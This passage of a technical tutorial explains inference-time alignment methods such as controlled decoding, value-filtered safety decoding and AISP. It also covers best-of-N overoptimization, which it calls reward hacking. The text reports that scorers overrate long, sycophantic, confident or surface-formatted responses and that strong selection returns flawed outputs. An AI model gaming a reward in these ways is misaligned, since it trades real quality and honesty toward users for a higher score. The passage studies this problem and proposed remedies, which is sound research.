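The simplest method labels every prefix with the score of the finished response. Mudgal and colleagues take it from FUDGE, a 2021 method by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein. A 150-token note that scores 1.3 produces 150 training examples, from its first word to the complete note, all labeled 1.3. The label for the first word is mostly noise, because the same word also begins notes that score −1.1. But the network is trained to minimize squared error, and the average score for a prefix does that, so the network learns the expected score.

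Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true expected scores. The training responses must come from the base model. If they came from skilled human writers, the network would learn how well those writers finish a text, and would overrate openings that the base model can't finish well.

Mudgal and colleagues' own method, CD-Q, labels an unfinished response with the average of the network's estimates for the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For the three tokens in the table, the estimates are 0, 1 and 2, so the label for the text before them is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Only a finished response gets its label from the reward model. Over many updates, these final scores affect the estimates for earlier and earlier prefixes. The soft value has a similar recursion,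 which averages the exponentials of the estimates and then takes the logarithm. With the same numbers and β = 1, it gives ln 2.793, or 1.03.

Bootstrapping removes some noise because each label averages over all possible next tokens rather than relying on the one the base model drew. It also works on responses that other models or people wrote, since the average uses the base model's probabilities. However, training needs those probabilities at every position, and the network partly learns from its own errors. When Mudgal and colleagues used both kinds of network to predict the length of finished responses, the FUDGE-style network's predictions were much noisier.

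Carleton and colleagues avoid bootstrapping because it can make training biased and unstable. They cut responses at random points, have the model write several continuations from each cut, and label the text before the cut with the continuations' average final score. Averaging reduces noise in the labels but requires generating more text.

Carleton and colleagues then repeat the process. They use the value network trained on the base model's responses to steer a second set of responses, then train a better value network on those. In the example with tokens A and B, the first round gives B a value of 1. In the second round, the steered system gets a score of 2 after B 88% of the time, so the average rises to 1.76. Subtracting the KL divergence of 0.33 gives 1.43, which is exactly the soft value. They prove that the values improve from round to round in an idealized setting with exact values.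 In their practical version, the values are approximate and the subtraction is optional.

### Why a reward model misjudges prefixes

A small project can avoid this training by using its existing reward model on unfinished text, as ARGS, a 2024 method by Maxim Khanov and colleagues, allows. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The program takes the base model's most likely next tokens, appends each to the text and scores the results. It adds a multiple of each score to the token's base probability and chooses the token with the highest total. The scores can come from either a value network or an off-the-shelf reward model.

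The objection to using a reward model is that it is trained only to score finished responses, and Nikulkov's results support this objection. Suppose the text so far is "Hi, I live next door". Adding a period makes it a complete but useless note, while adding "and" makes it a fragment that could become a good one. Because the reward model is trained on complete notes, it may well score the period higher. A value network scores each token by what is likely to follow it.

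In *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested ARGS with reward models trained on whole responses. ARGS reached a lower average reward than best-of-1024 in all 12 combinations of two prompt sets, three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two reward models. With Llama 3 8B, the reward model UltraRM and prompts from Anthropic's public collection, the averages were −9.27 for ARGS and −2.62 for best-of-1024.

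Kanai and colleagues attribute the low scores to the use of a whole-response reward model. The scores are consistent with that objection but don't prove it. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 responses where ARGS generates one, and the comparison doesn't include the base model's ordinary output or ARGS with a scorer trained on prefixes. It includes RE-Control, which trains a value network on the base model's internal states and adjusts those states to raise the predicted value. RE-Control beat ARGS in 9 of the 12 combinations but, like ARGS, scored below best-of-1024 in all 12.

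Later methods replace the reward model with a scorer meant for unfinished text. Like Controlled Decoding, Value Augmented Sampling (Seungwook Han and colleagues, 2024) learns values for the base model's own continuations and uses them to adjust each token's probability. GenARM (Yuancheng Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that scores each token as the text grows. To balance several qualities, GenARM trains one such model for each and adds their rewards.

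Another option is to keep the ordinary reward model and score only complete responses. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* does this by repeatedly cutting a response and having the base model write a new ending. By default it makes 12 attempts, one after another. On open-ended tasks with the pre-trained Qwen3 8B, this took an average of 415 seconds per question, compared with 21 seconds for ordinary generation. The reward model can be small. With Qwen2.5 7B, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters led to 72.0% correct answers on a mathematics test, and one with 8 billion led to 72.2%.

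### Scoring fewer tokens

The token rule needs a value for every possible next token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so scoring each separately for a 150-token note would take about 7.5 million calls to the value network. There are three main ways to reduce this number:

| Method | Calls for a 150-token note |
| --- | --- |
| Score every possible next token separately | 7.5 million |
| Score only the 20 most likely tokens | 3,000 |
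| Use a network with one output per token | 150 |
| Choose among four blocks of 30 tokens at a time | 20 |

Carleton and colleagues score only the base model's k most likely tokens and give the others zero probability. This rarely loses a good token, since most of the vocabulary makes no sense at any given point. But a token outside the top k can't be chosen, even if the value network would have scored it highly. They also keep the value network small, starting from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama for base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

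A value network can instead have one output for each token in the vocabulary, like a language model. It processes the text so far once and predicts a value for every possible next token. Mudgal and colleagues' token-level version works this way, with one call per token. Predicting a token's value before the token is in the input is harder than scoring text that already contains it. FUDGE-style training also gives the network little direct evidence, because each position in a response provides a label only for the token that came next.

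Scoring in blocks needs the fewest calls, though each call covers more text. The 20 blocks in the table contain 600 tokens in total.

### Choosing one block at a time

Blockwise selection applies best-of-N to short pieces of a response:

1. Starting from the text so far, draw K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Score each extended text with the value network.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest value and discard the others.
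4. Repeat until the kept continuation ends the response.

For the note about the dog, let K be 4 and M be 30. In the first round, the base model writes four openings. One threatens to call the police, and the value network gives it a low value. The system keeps a friendly opening, and in the second round the base model writes four continuations of it. After five rounds, the note has 150 tokens and the base model has generated 600, the same number as for best-of-4.

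Best-of-4 can't show anything until all four notes are complete. Blockwise selection can show the first 30 tokens as soon as the value network has scored the first round. If the base model writes 50 tokens per second in each of the four parallel samples, the user waits 0.6 seconds for the first words instead of 3 seconds, plus the scoring time. The complete note doesn't arrive any sooner, because the base model still writes 150 tokens in sequence and the program stops five times for scoring. The system also can't retract a block the user has already seen if the rest of the note turns out badly.

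Blockwise selection can also steer more strongly for the same amount of generated text. Suppose each of the five blocks adds an independent, equally variable amount to the final score, and the value network judges each amount perfectly. Choosing the best of four blocks five times then raises the score by 1.03 × √5, or 2.30 standard deviations. Best-of-64 raises it by 2.34 but generates 16 times as many tokens. The two methods also have similar KL divergences. Mudgal and colleagues bound the divergence of blockwise selection by the best-of-K formula times the number of blocks, which here gives 5 × 0.64, or 3.2 nats. The gain is smaller in practice because the quality of one part of a response depends on the others and value networks make errors.

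If a block is as long as the whole response, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens because longer blocks would have lost the method's efficiency advantage over best-of-N.

### What Controlled Decoding achieved

In most of their experiments, Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest PaLM 2 model they worked with, as the base model and fine-tuned the value network from it. Their first task was to produce longer replies to Reddit conversations, scored by the logarithm of their length. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. Length is a convenient test because the true score is known and there is no human judgement to learn.

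The results were less impressive on tasks that depended on human preferences. For helpful and harmless dialogue, Mudgal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's collection of human choices and had a larger PaLM 2 model judge the replies. Changing individual token probabilities improved little on fine-tuning methods. Choosing blocks improved on them substantially, but less than best-of-N did. For summaries of Reddit posts, choosing blocks again did better than a fine-tuning method and worse than best-of-N.

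The scorers' accuracy helps explain this. The reward model agreed with 70.9% of people's choices between finished responses, and the two value networks with 62.9% and 63.1%. By the earlier formula for bell-curve scores, these accuracies correspond to correlations with true quality of about 0.61 for the reward model and 0.40 for the value networks. The value networks would therefore give only about two thirds of the reward model's gain even on complete text, and prefixes are harder to judge. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the difference.

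The value network also worked with two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and did about as well as best-of-N with them. This is useful for anyone who expects to replace the base model. It is a little surprising, because a value depends on which model generates the rest of the text, but these models came from the same family and probably continue text in similar ways. An operator who switched to an unrelated base model would need to check the values again.

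Steering towards helpfulness and harmlessness made the replies longer, so in another experiment Mudgal and colleagues combined that score with a penalty for length. This kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate. They could adjust the balance between the two scores during generation, whereas reinforcement learning would have needed a new training run for each setting.

### Several values at once

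In MAVIS, Carleton and colleagues extend adjustable steering by training a separate value network for each quality, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humor. The user sets a weight for each quality, and the program adds the weighted values together before applying the token rule.

Adding expected scores this way is exact because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but adding soft values generally isn't. Suppose half the continuations score 2 for helpfulness and 0 for humor, and the other half score 0 and 2. With equal weights, every continuation has a combined score of 1, so the combined soft value is also 1. But each quality has a soft value of 1.43, so the weighted sum of the two is also 1.43. This sum is too high because it includes the gains from favoring each quality separately, when improving one reduces the other.

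In the main experiments, Carleton and colleagues used Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on examples of the task. They trained the value networks for up to four rounds. MAVIS matched or exceeded the reward-model scores of reinforcement learning with a separate training run for each set of weights. They then gave helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight and had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compare MAVIS's responses with those of three fine-tuning methods. Reward Soups averages the weights of models fine-tuned for different qualities, MOD combines their predictions, and MOODPO trains one model to follow weights given in the prompt.

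| Compared with | MAVIS wins, Llama 2 7B | MAVIS wins, Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOD | 56.5% | 59.5% |
| Reward Soups | 67.5% | 62% |
| MOODPO | 35.5% | 62% |

Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, with the responses judged in both orders. The results on the reward models deserve more caution, because Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until MAVIS beat the other methods' average reward on the test prompts at a similar or lower KL divergence. Stopping at that point favors MAVIS, and a fair test would then have used new prompts.

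Carleton and colleagues compared MAVIS with GenARM's successor, PARM, rather than with GenARM itself. PARM had consistently done better than GenARM in earlier work, but it uses a single token-level reward model for all the qualities, so adding a new quality means retraining it. When MAVIS steered Alpaca 7B towards one quality alone, its reward was 36% higher than PARM's for helpfulness and 22% higher for harmlessness. These percentages mean little by themselves because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. With equal weights on the two qualities, the judge preferred MAVIS 52% of the time, but 100 prompts are too few to distinguish that from a tie. MAVIS used a much smaller scorer than PARM, whose scorer was itself based on Alpaca 7B. But training MAVIS is more complicated than fine-tuning one model per quality and may take longer.

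### Filtering tokens instead of tilting them

The tilt changes the probability of every token, even when all the likely continuations are acceptable. Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding for cases where the score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The expected score is then the probability that the finished response will be safe. The program removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

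Suppose three tokens have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lead to a safe response 40%, 90% and 95% of the time. With c = 0.5, the filter removes the first token and gives the others probabilities of 60% and 40%. Tilting with β = 1 gives 37%, 37% and 26%, so the first token remains common despite being the riskiest. Tilting with β = 0.1 reduces the first token's probability to about 0.5%, but also makes the third token more likely than the second, although both lead to a safe response at least 90% of the time.

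The filter comes with a limit on unnecessary interventions, which are changes to responses that would have been safe anyway. If the base model gives a safe response to a prompt with probability p, the share of its safe responses that the filter would disturb is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.9, this limit is 11% for c = 0.5 and 2.8% for c = 0.2. The proof uses the ratio (1 − V)/V. Among responses that end safely, this ratio stays constant on average from token to token, so it rarely rises far above its starting value of (1 − p)/p. The limit holds only for exact values of V. For a trained value network, Einbinder and colleagues instead set the threshold using safe responses held out of training.

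To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, the program draws several tokens from the base model and accepts the first one that passes the filter. If none passes, it takes the drawn token with the highest value. The value network is small, with three layers, and takes the base model's internal state as input.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three instruction-following models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The filter kept responses closer to the base model's than the other steering methods did, and it balanced safety and helpfulness as well or better. On prompts from Anthropic's collection, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5% with the filter and to 90.5% with Controlled Decoding. Llama 3.1 8B both provided the safety labels for training and judged the results, so the filter would score well even where it had learned that model's consistent mistakes.

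They also added random noise to the values to test how much errors matter. The filter should tolerate errors well, because an error changes the outcome only if it moves a token across the threshold. Across three datasets and five noise levels (including no noise), the filter produced more harmless responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 cases. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the two methods had quite different settings. Controlled Decoding used its weakest setting, at which the formula can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. The filter's settings allowed it to disturb 45% to 85% of safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to give similar thresholds on the average value, but a project that needs few interventions would use a much lower setting for the filter.

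### Steering without a value network

Kanai and colleagues change next-token probabilities without training a value network. Their method, AISP, acts on the pre-logits, the list of numbers from which the language model's last layer computes the logits. It adds a random list of numbers to the pre-logits at every position, generates a complete response and scores it with an ordinary reward model. After 32 responses, it averages the random numbers, giving more weight to those that led to high scores. The next 32 responses use random numbers centered on this average. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the highest-scoring response from all rounds.

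AISP still approximates a tilted distribution, but over the random numbers instead of over text. Its theory is based on ln E[exp(score/λ)], where the expectation is over complete responses and λ plays the same role as β. Multiplying this quantity by λ gives the soft value before the first token. AISP never has to estimate the value of a partial response, so the objection to ARGS doesn't apply.

AISP achieved a higher average reward than best-of-1024, using the same number of responses, in all 12 combinations of prompts, base model and reward model. With Llama 3 8B and UltraRM, on questions from Reddit, AISP averaged −1.39 and best-of-1024 averaged −2.38. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred AISP's response in 51% of comparisons and the best-of-1024 response in 42%. On Anthropic's prompts, the averages were closer, at −2.45 for AISP and −2.62 for best-of-1024, and GPT-4 preferred each method's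 response in 41% of comparisons.

The rounds must run one after another. On one A100 graphics card, a round took 7.75 seconds for responses of 128 tokens, so 32 rounds would take about four minutes per prompt. Best-of-1024 would take about as long if the card processed 32 responses at a time, but could finish much sooner on several cards. Kanai and colleagues also process several prompts together, with fewer responses per round, which reduced the time to 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32. Sorting the prompts by length reduced it further, to 7.38.

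### Is the next token the right place to intervene?

*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods such as Controlled Decoding and ARGS for acting only on the language model's output layer, after the model has processed the request and formed its internal representation of what to say. These methods can change the probabilities of words but not that representation, and they depend on whatever standard of good behavior the scoring network has learned implicitly.

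Their alternative is a separate module that estimates how safe the base model's internal states are and computes a correction. The module inserts this correction after the prompt as 5 to 10 extra vectors, which the base model processes like tokens. The base model's weights stay fixed. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, the module reduced the share of successful attacks on Llama 3.2 3B from 67.0% to 18.5%. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced it to 37.0% and RE-Control to 30.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, reduced it to 25.5%. Generation took 52% to 65% longer with the module.

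This comparison doesn't test the criticism, because none of the other methods changes token probabilities with a value network. RE-Control uses a value network but applies it to the internal states, which is the kind of intervention recommended in the criticism. Chen and colleagues also report a "harmful score" that fell by more than 70% in most cases, but their own module computes that score, so the HarmBench results are better evidence.

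The derivation of the token rule also limits this criticism. If the soft values are exact, adjusting the probabilities one token at a time produces the same distribution as reweighting whole responses, so it also accounts for any differences in meaning that the score measures.

Real value networks are far from exact, though, and Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue experiment partly supports the criticism. Steering single tokens barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while choosing among blocks of text with the same kind of network improved them substantially. A likely reason is that one more token usually changes the expected score by less than the network's error, whereas two blocks can differ enough for the network to rank them correctly.

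## Why stronger selection on a learned score can lower quality

The more candidates a system samples, the more likely it is to draw one that the scoring network badly overrates. Suppose 1 response in 100 from the base model has a flaw that gives it a higher score than any good response. Best-of-N then returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the N candidates has the flaw. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 4% at N = 4, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256.

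Suppose the quality of the other 99% follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network ranks those responses perfectly. The flawed responses all have a quality of −1.

| N | Chance of returning a flawed response | Average quality | Chance of beating a single draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.95 | 78% |
| 16 | 15% | 1.36 | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 0.76 | 59% |
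| 256 | 92% | −0.71 | 23% |

Up to about N = 16, quality rises because picking better ordinary responses helps more than the growing share of flawed ones hurts. Beyond that, quality falls while the average score keeps rising, and at N = 256 the system does worse than the base model alone. This decline is called overoptimization, or reward hacking in many papers.

An accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. Only 2% of random pairs contain one flawed and one ordinary response, so this network ranks more than 98% of pairs correctly and would make about three mistakes in a test with 200 comparisons.

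### Why ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall

A high score is partly luck even when the network has no such flaw. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction in which every bidder estimates an item's value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated it, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much this costs when the score equals quality plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. A response that scores s points above average is then better than average by

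s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. A higher score still means higher expected quality, so stronger selection never lowers expected quality.

Quality falls only if the scorer's errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses than among ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues expect this when selection picks responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer responses were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer responses, no matter how long they get.

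### The fitted law

Measuring how quality changes with N would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and used the rest for testing. They then selected responses with a smaller reward model and measured their quality with the gold reward model. The base model had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and did not change during best-of-N.

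Average quality, measured from the base model's average, closely followed

quality = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL.

The KL divergence here comes from the usual best-of-N formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to the scorer's failures on unfamiliar responses. Ordinary noise lowers a below the value expected from the score alone.

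The slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the peak's position, as the maximum quality.) With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or N of about 147.

| N | KL divergence, in nats | d | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
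| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Here, 16 candidates give 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the computation, so an operator who isn't sure where the peak is loses little by choosing a small N.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than if it had been fitted to all the data afterwards.

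Larger scorers had a smaller b and reached higher quality, and a and b both changed smoothly with the number of parameters. If a stays the same, halving b doubles the peak quality and quadruples the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. In the example, the peak would move to 16 nats, which requires about 24 million candidates, so in practice the system would never reach it.

More labels also raised quality and reduced overoptimization, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than guessing. New labels helped more than repeated ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave an average test loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. The threshold of 2,000 comes from these models and a broad mix of instructions, so it may not apply to a small project.

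The size of the base model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because its responses were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

Training the language model instead of reranking its responses doesn't avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues also found that quality rose and then fell with reinforcement learning, which needed far more divergence from the original model than reranking did to reach the same quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) study overoptimization in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

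### What a simulated judge can't show

One riddle in the paper illustrates both overoptimization and the weakness of the experiment. The question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a scorer of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned the right answer, a sponge. Best-of-100 returned a remark about tornadoes, and best-of-30,000 a description of a pothole:

| Response | N | Small scorer | Gold scorer |
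| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sponge | 10 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| A tornado | 100 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| A pothole | 30,000 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scorer corrected the small scorer's mistake about the tornado, but then rated the pothole above the sponge. Few people would agree with that ranking, yet it counts as an improvement in the experiment.

The experiment measures only the gap between the small scorer and the gold scorer. It doesn't measure the gap between the gold scorer and what people choose, or between what they choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand from an earlier project that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The labelers who preferred copied summaries, described earlier, are a similar case. If the gold scorer had learned that preference, the small scorers would have learned it too, and the measured quality would have gone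 up.

The gold and small scorers also came from the same family of models, so they may share mistakes. The gold scorer's scores didn't vary with fatigue or changes of mind, as people's judgments do. For these reasons, the results probably understate the danger of strong selection with a scorer trained on human labels. The general shape of the curve is more reliable than any particular value of N.

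### Later tests

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to measure how the best achievable quality depends on the number of labels. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, and they trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average quality reached at any N.

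This peak quality was approximately a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation among ten scorers with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The gain from each additional comparison therefore shrinks quickly. Going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons adds about a third more quality than going from 150,000 to 300,000, which takes 250 times as many new comparisons.

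The exact formula is less certain. A constant plus a multiple of ln M fitted the same ten scorers almost as well, at 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 95% and 96%, below the 97% to 99% given in the paper's abstract. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the scorer with 600 comparisons had seen only two prompts. A project that spreads 600 labels over 600 prompts might do considerably better. The judge was again a reward model, so the experiment did not test whether the law holds with human judges.

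Their theory also helps explain the fall in quality. It assumes an ideal scorer that gives each response its expected quality given all the labels, so a response the labels contain no information about gets an average score. Selecting harder on such a score never lowers average quality, though the gain levels off. Real networks can lose quality because they sometimes give very high scores to responses their training data contains little information about.

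The gain levels off when the KL divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Best-of-N's divergence is about ln N − 1, so the number of candidates at which the gain levels off grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The theory doesn't give a value for this N, because the value depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others.

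### Is best-of-N the best way to use an imperfect score?

Two theoretical papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can fall well short of the best possible method, while Sriraman and Block prove that it is optimal if N is well chosen.

Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's error by ε², the average squared difference between the score and true quality over the base model's responses. They compare best-of-N with some better model, and use a number C to describe how much more often that model writes its typical responses than the base model does. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, best-of-N falls short of the better model by at most

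C/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the candidates are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Some individual errors can be large even when the average error is small. For example, a scorer with ε = 0.05 can overrate 1% of responses by 0.5, since 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05².

With C = 27 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are equal at N = 900 and add up to 0.06. The best possible method has a shortfall of about ε√C, or 0.005. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of N closes this gap. But if the better model makes each response at most M times as likely as the sampled model does, best-of-N with about M candidates comes close to the optimum.

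Sriraman and Block instead use the scorer's error on pairs of responses and measure success by the win rate against the base model. The two results don't conflict, because a very bad response can lower average quality a lot but counts as only one loss in the win rate.

Suppose the flawed responses in the example at the start of this section have a quality of −10 instead of −1. At N = 16, the system still beats a single draw 80% of the time, but its average quality is 0.02, compared with −0.10 for the base model. The best N is about 10 for win rate and 5 for average quality. Win rate is a reasonable goal for a system that drafts notes to neighbors, because the user can discard a bad draft. Average quality is the better goal if one terrible response would do more harm than many slightly better ones would do good.

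Both papers prove that best-of-N can lower quality when N is too large. They disagree only about whether choosing N well is enough. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with the right N mostly did better than the more complicated alternative or needed fewer samples.

### What scorers overrate

Length is the best-known example. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments, optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Long answers are often better because they contain more information, so a scorer can predict most choices correctly from length. Best-of-N then selects answers that are long for other reasons, such as repetition. The note about the barking dog that was three times as long as its rival won this way.

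Scorers can also overrate agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing response that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one. Scorers are likely to overrate a confident tone too, because a labeler who can't check an answer may judge it by how sure it sounds, and a network trained on that labeler's choices will learn to do the same.

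Yu, Wu and Block (2026) add in *From Curiosity to Caution* that reward models are known to favor certain formatting and other surface patterns that don't make an answer more correct.

Some of these errors come from the network and others from the labels. If the labelers preferred long answers, a network that scores long answers highly fits its data correctly, and a test against those labelers' choices will show no error. An operator can catch some of these cases by comparing the selected responses with randomly chosen ones on features that are easy to count, such as words, headings, exclamation marks and sentences that begin by agreeing with the user.

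### Choosing N with human judgements

The most direct remedy is to find out where quality stops rising. An operator could take 100 prompts that weren't used for training, sample 64 candidates for each, and pick the highest-scoring of the first 4, of the first 16 and of all 64. A person who doesn't know which response is which then compares each pick with one more random response from the base model, for a total of 300 judgements. Each win rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the test can detect a drop from 83% to 59% but can't locate the peak exactly. An approximate location is good enough because quality usually changes little near the peak.

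HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates quality at every N from one set of graded responses. It weights each grade by N × uᴺ⁻¹, the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at score percentile u. The weighted average is the expected quality at that N, and HedgeTune searches for the N at which this average stops rising.

HedgeTune needs far more grades than a small project can collect from people. At N = 64, 63% of the weight falls on the top 1/64 of scores, but a random sample of 200 responses includes only about three from that range. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 responses for each of 800 prompts, all graded by a reward model. They suggest using a language model or a larger reward model as the judge, which brings back the problem of a simulated judge.

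Their main theorem is that, as N grows, expected quality follows one of four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise and then a fall, or a fall and then a rise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, which the theorem doesn't support.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it covers any bounded, non-negative measure of quality. Suppose a response is good if its score is in the lower half, or between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good response 60% of the time at N = 1, 39% at N = 3, 95% at N = 50 and 37% at N = 1,000. Quality changes direction twice as N grows, but the theorem allows only one change. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, which is probably the usual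 case. But it is safer to test several widely spaced values of N than to stop at the first one that does worse.

The operator also has to use a single N for every prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that the N at which selection starts to lower quality can differ between prompts, and that the operator may have no way to find it for each one.

### Selecting less greedily

Khalaf and colleagues also recommend hedging, which means not always trusting the highest score. One way is soft best-of-N, which picks among the candidates at random with a preference for high scores. Another is their own best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random for each request and returns the one with the highest score. Its only setting is the average number of candidates. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted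 distribution with the same average score.

One experiment tested hedging on 60,000 responses to one prompt, with the scores altered so that the top 5% were in the wrong order. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned β gave 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-N. Another experiment used small scorers, with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuned soft best-of-N kept quality at its peak in the runs where quality under ordinary best-of-N rose and then declined. When a scorer was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it.

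These results compare hedging with best-of-N with too large an N. Hedging has a much smaller advantage when N is well chosen. Suppose the top 1% of scores belong to flawed responses. Soft best-of-N, applied to score percentiles with β = 0.1 and an unlimited supply of candidates, returns a flawed response 9.5% of the time, and the average percentile of its picks is 90. Ordinary best-of-10 returns a flawed response 9.6% of the time with an average percentile of 91, and needs only ten candidates. Hedging is most useful when N is already fixed for some other reason, or when variety is desirable in itself.

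### Penalizing unlikely responses

Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N limits how much more often any response can come out than it would from the base model. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, multiplies a response's base probability by

(score − λ)/β,

or by zero if this is negative. The program estimates λ from the candidates so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, while in the tilted distribution it grows exponentially.

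If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier can't exceed 11. A flaw found in 1% of the base model's responses therefore appears in at most 11% of the output, however many candidates the program samples. With best-of-N, the multiplier can be as large as N. Huang and colleagues prove that their method achieves the best possible guarantee for average quality when β is set correctly, and that more sampling never pushes quality below a guaranteed level. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased with best-of-N, but didn't fall with their method.

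Choosing β is as hard as choosing N, because the best value depends on the scorer's unknown error. Yu and colleagues also consider the method too conservative, because it limits all unusual responses equally, including those that are better. Sriraman and Block prove that, when the goal is to win comparisons, the method can do arbitrarily worse than their variant, which penalizes only the part of a response's selection probability that exceeds M times its probability under the base model. They also prove that their variant is optimal for the win rate and that its performance doesn't decline as N grows.

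### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several scorers trained separately, often from different random starting weights. The system can rank candidates by the average of the members' scores or, more cautiously, by the lowest. A response that scores well only because of one network's accidental quirk will then usually lose, because the other networks don't share that quirk.

Ensembles can't remove errors that all their members share. If labelers preferred long answers, every network trained on their choices will tend to overrate length, so even the lowest of four scores will be too high for a long answer. Aouad and colleagues count ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, state in their paper's title that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

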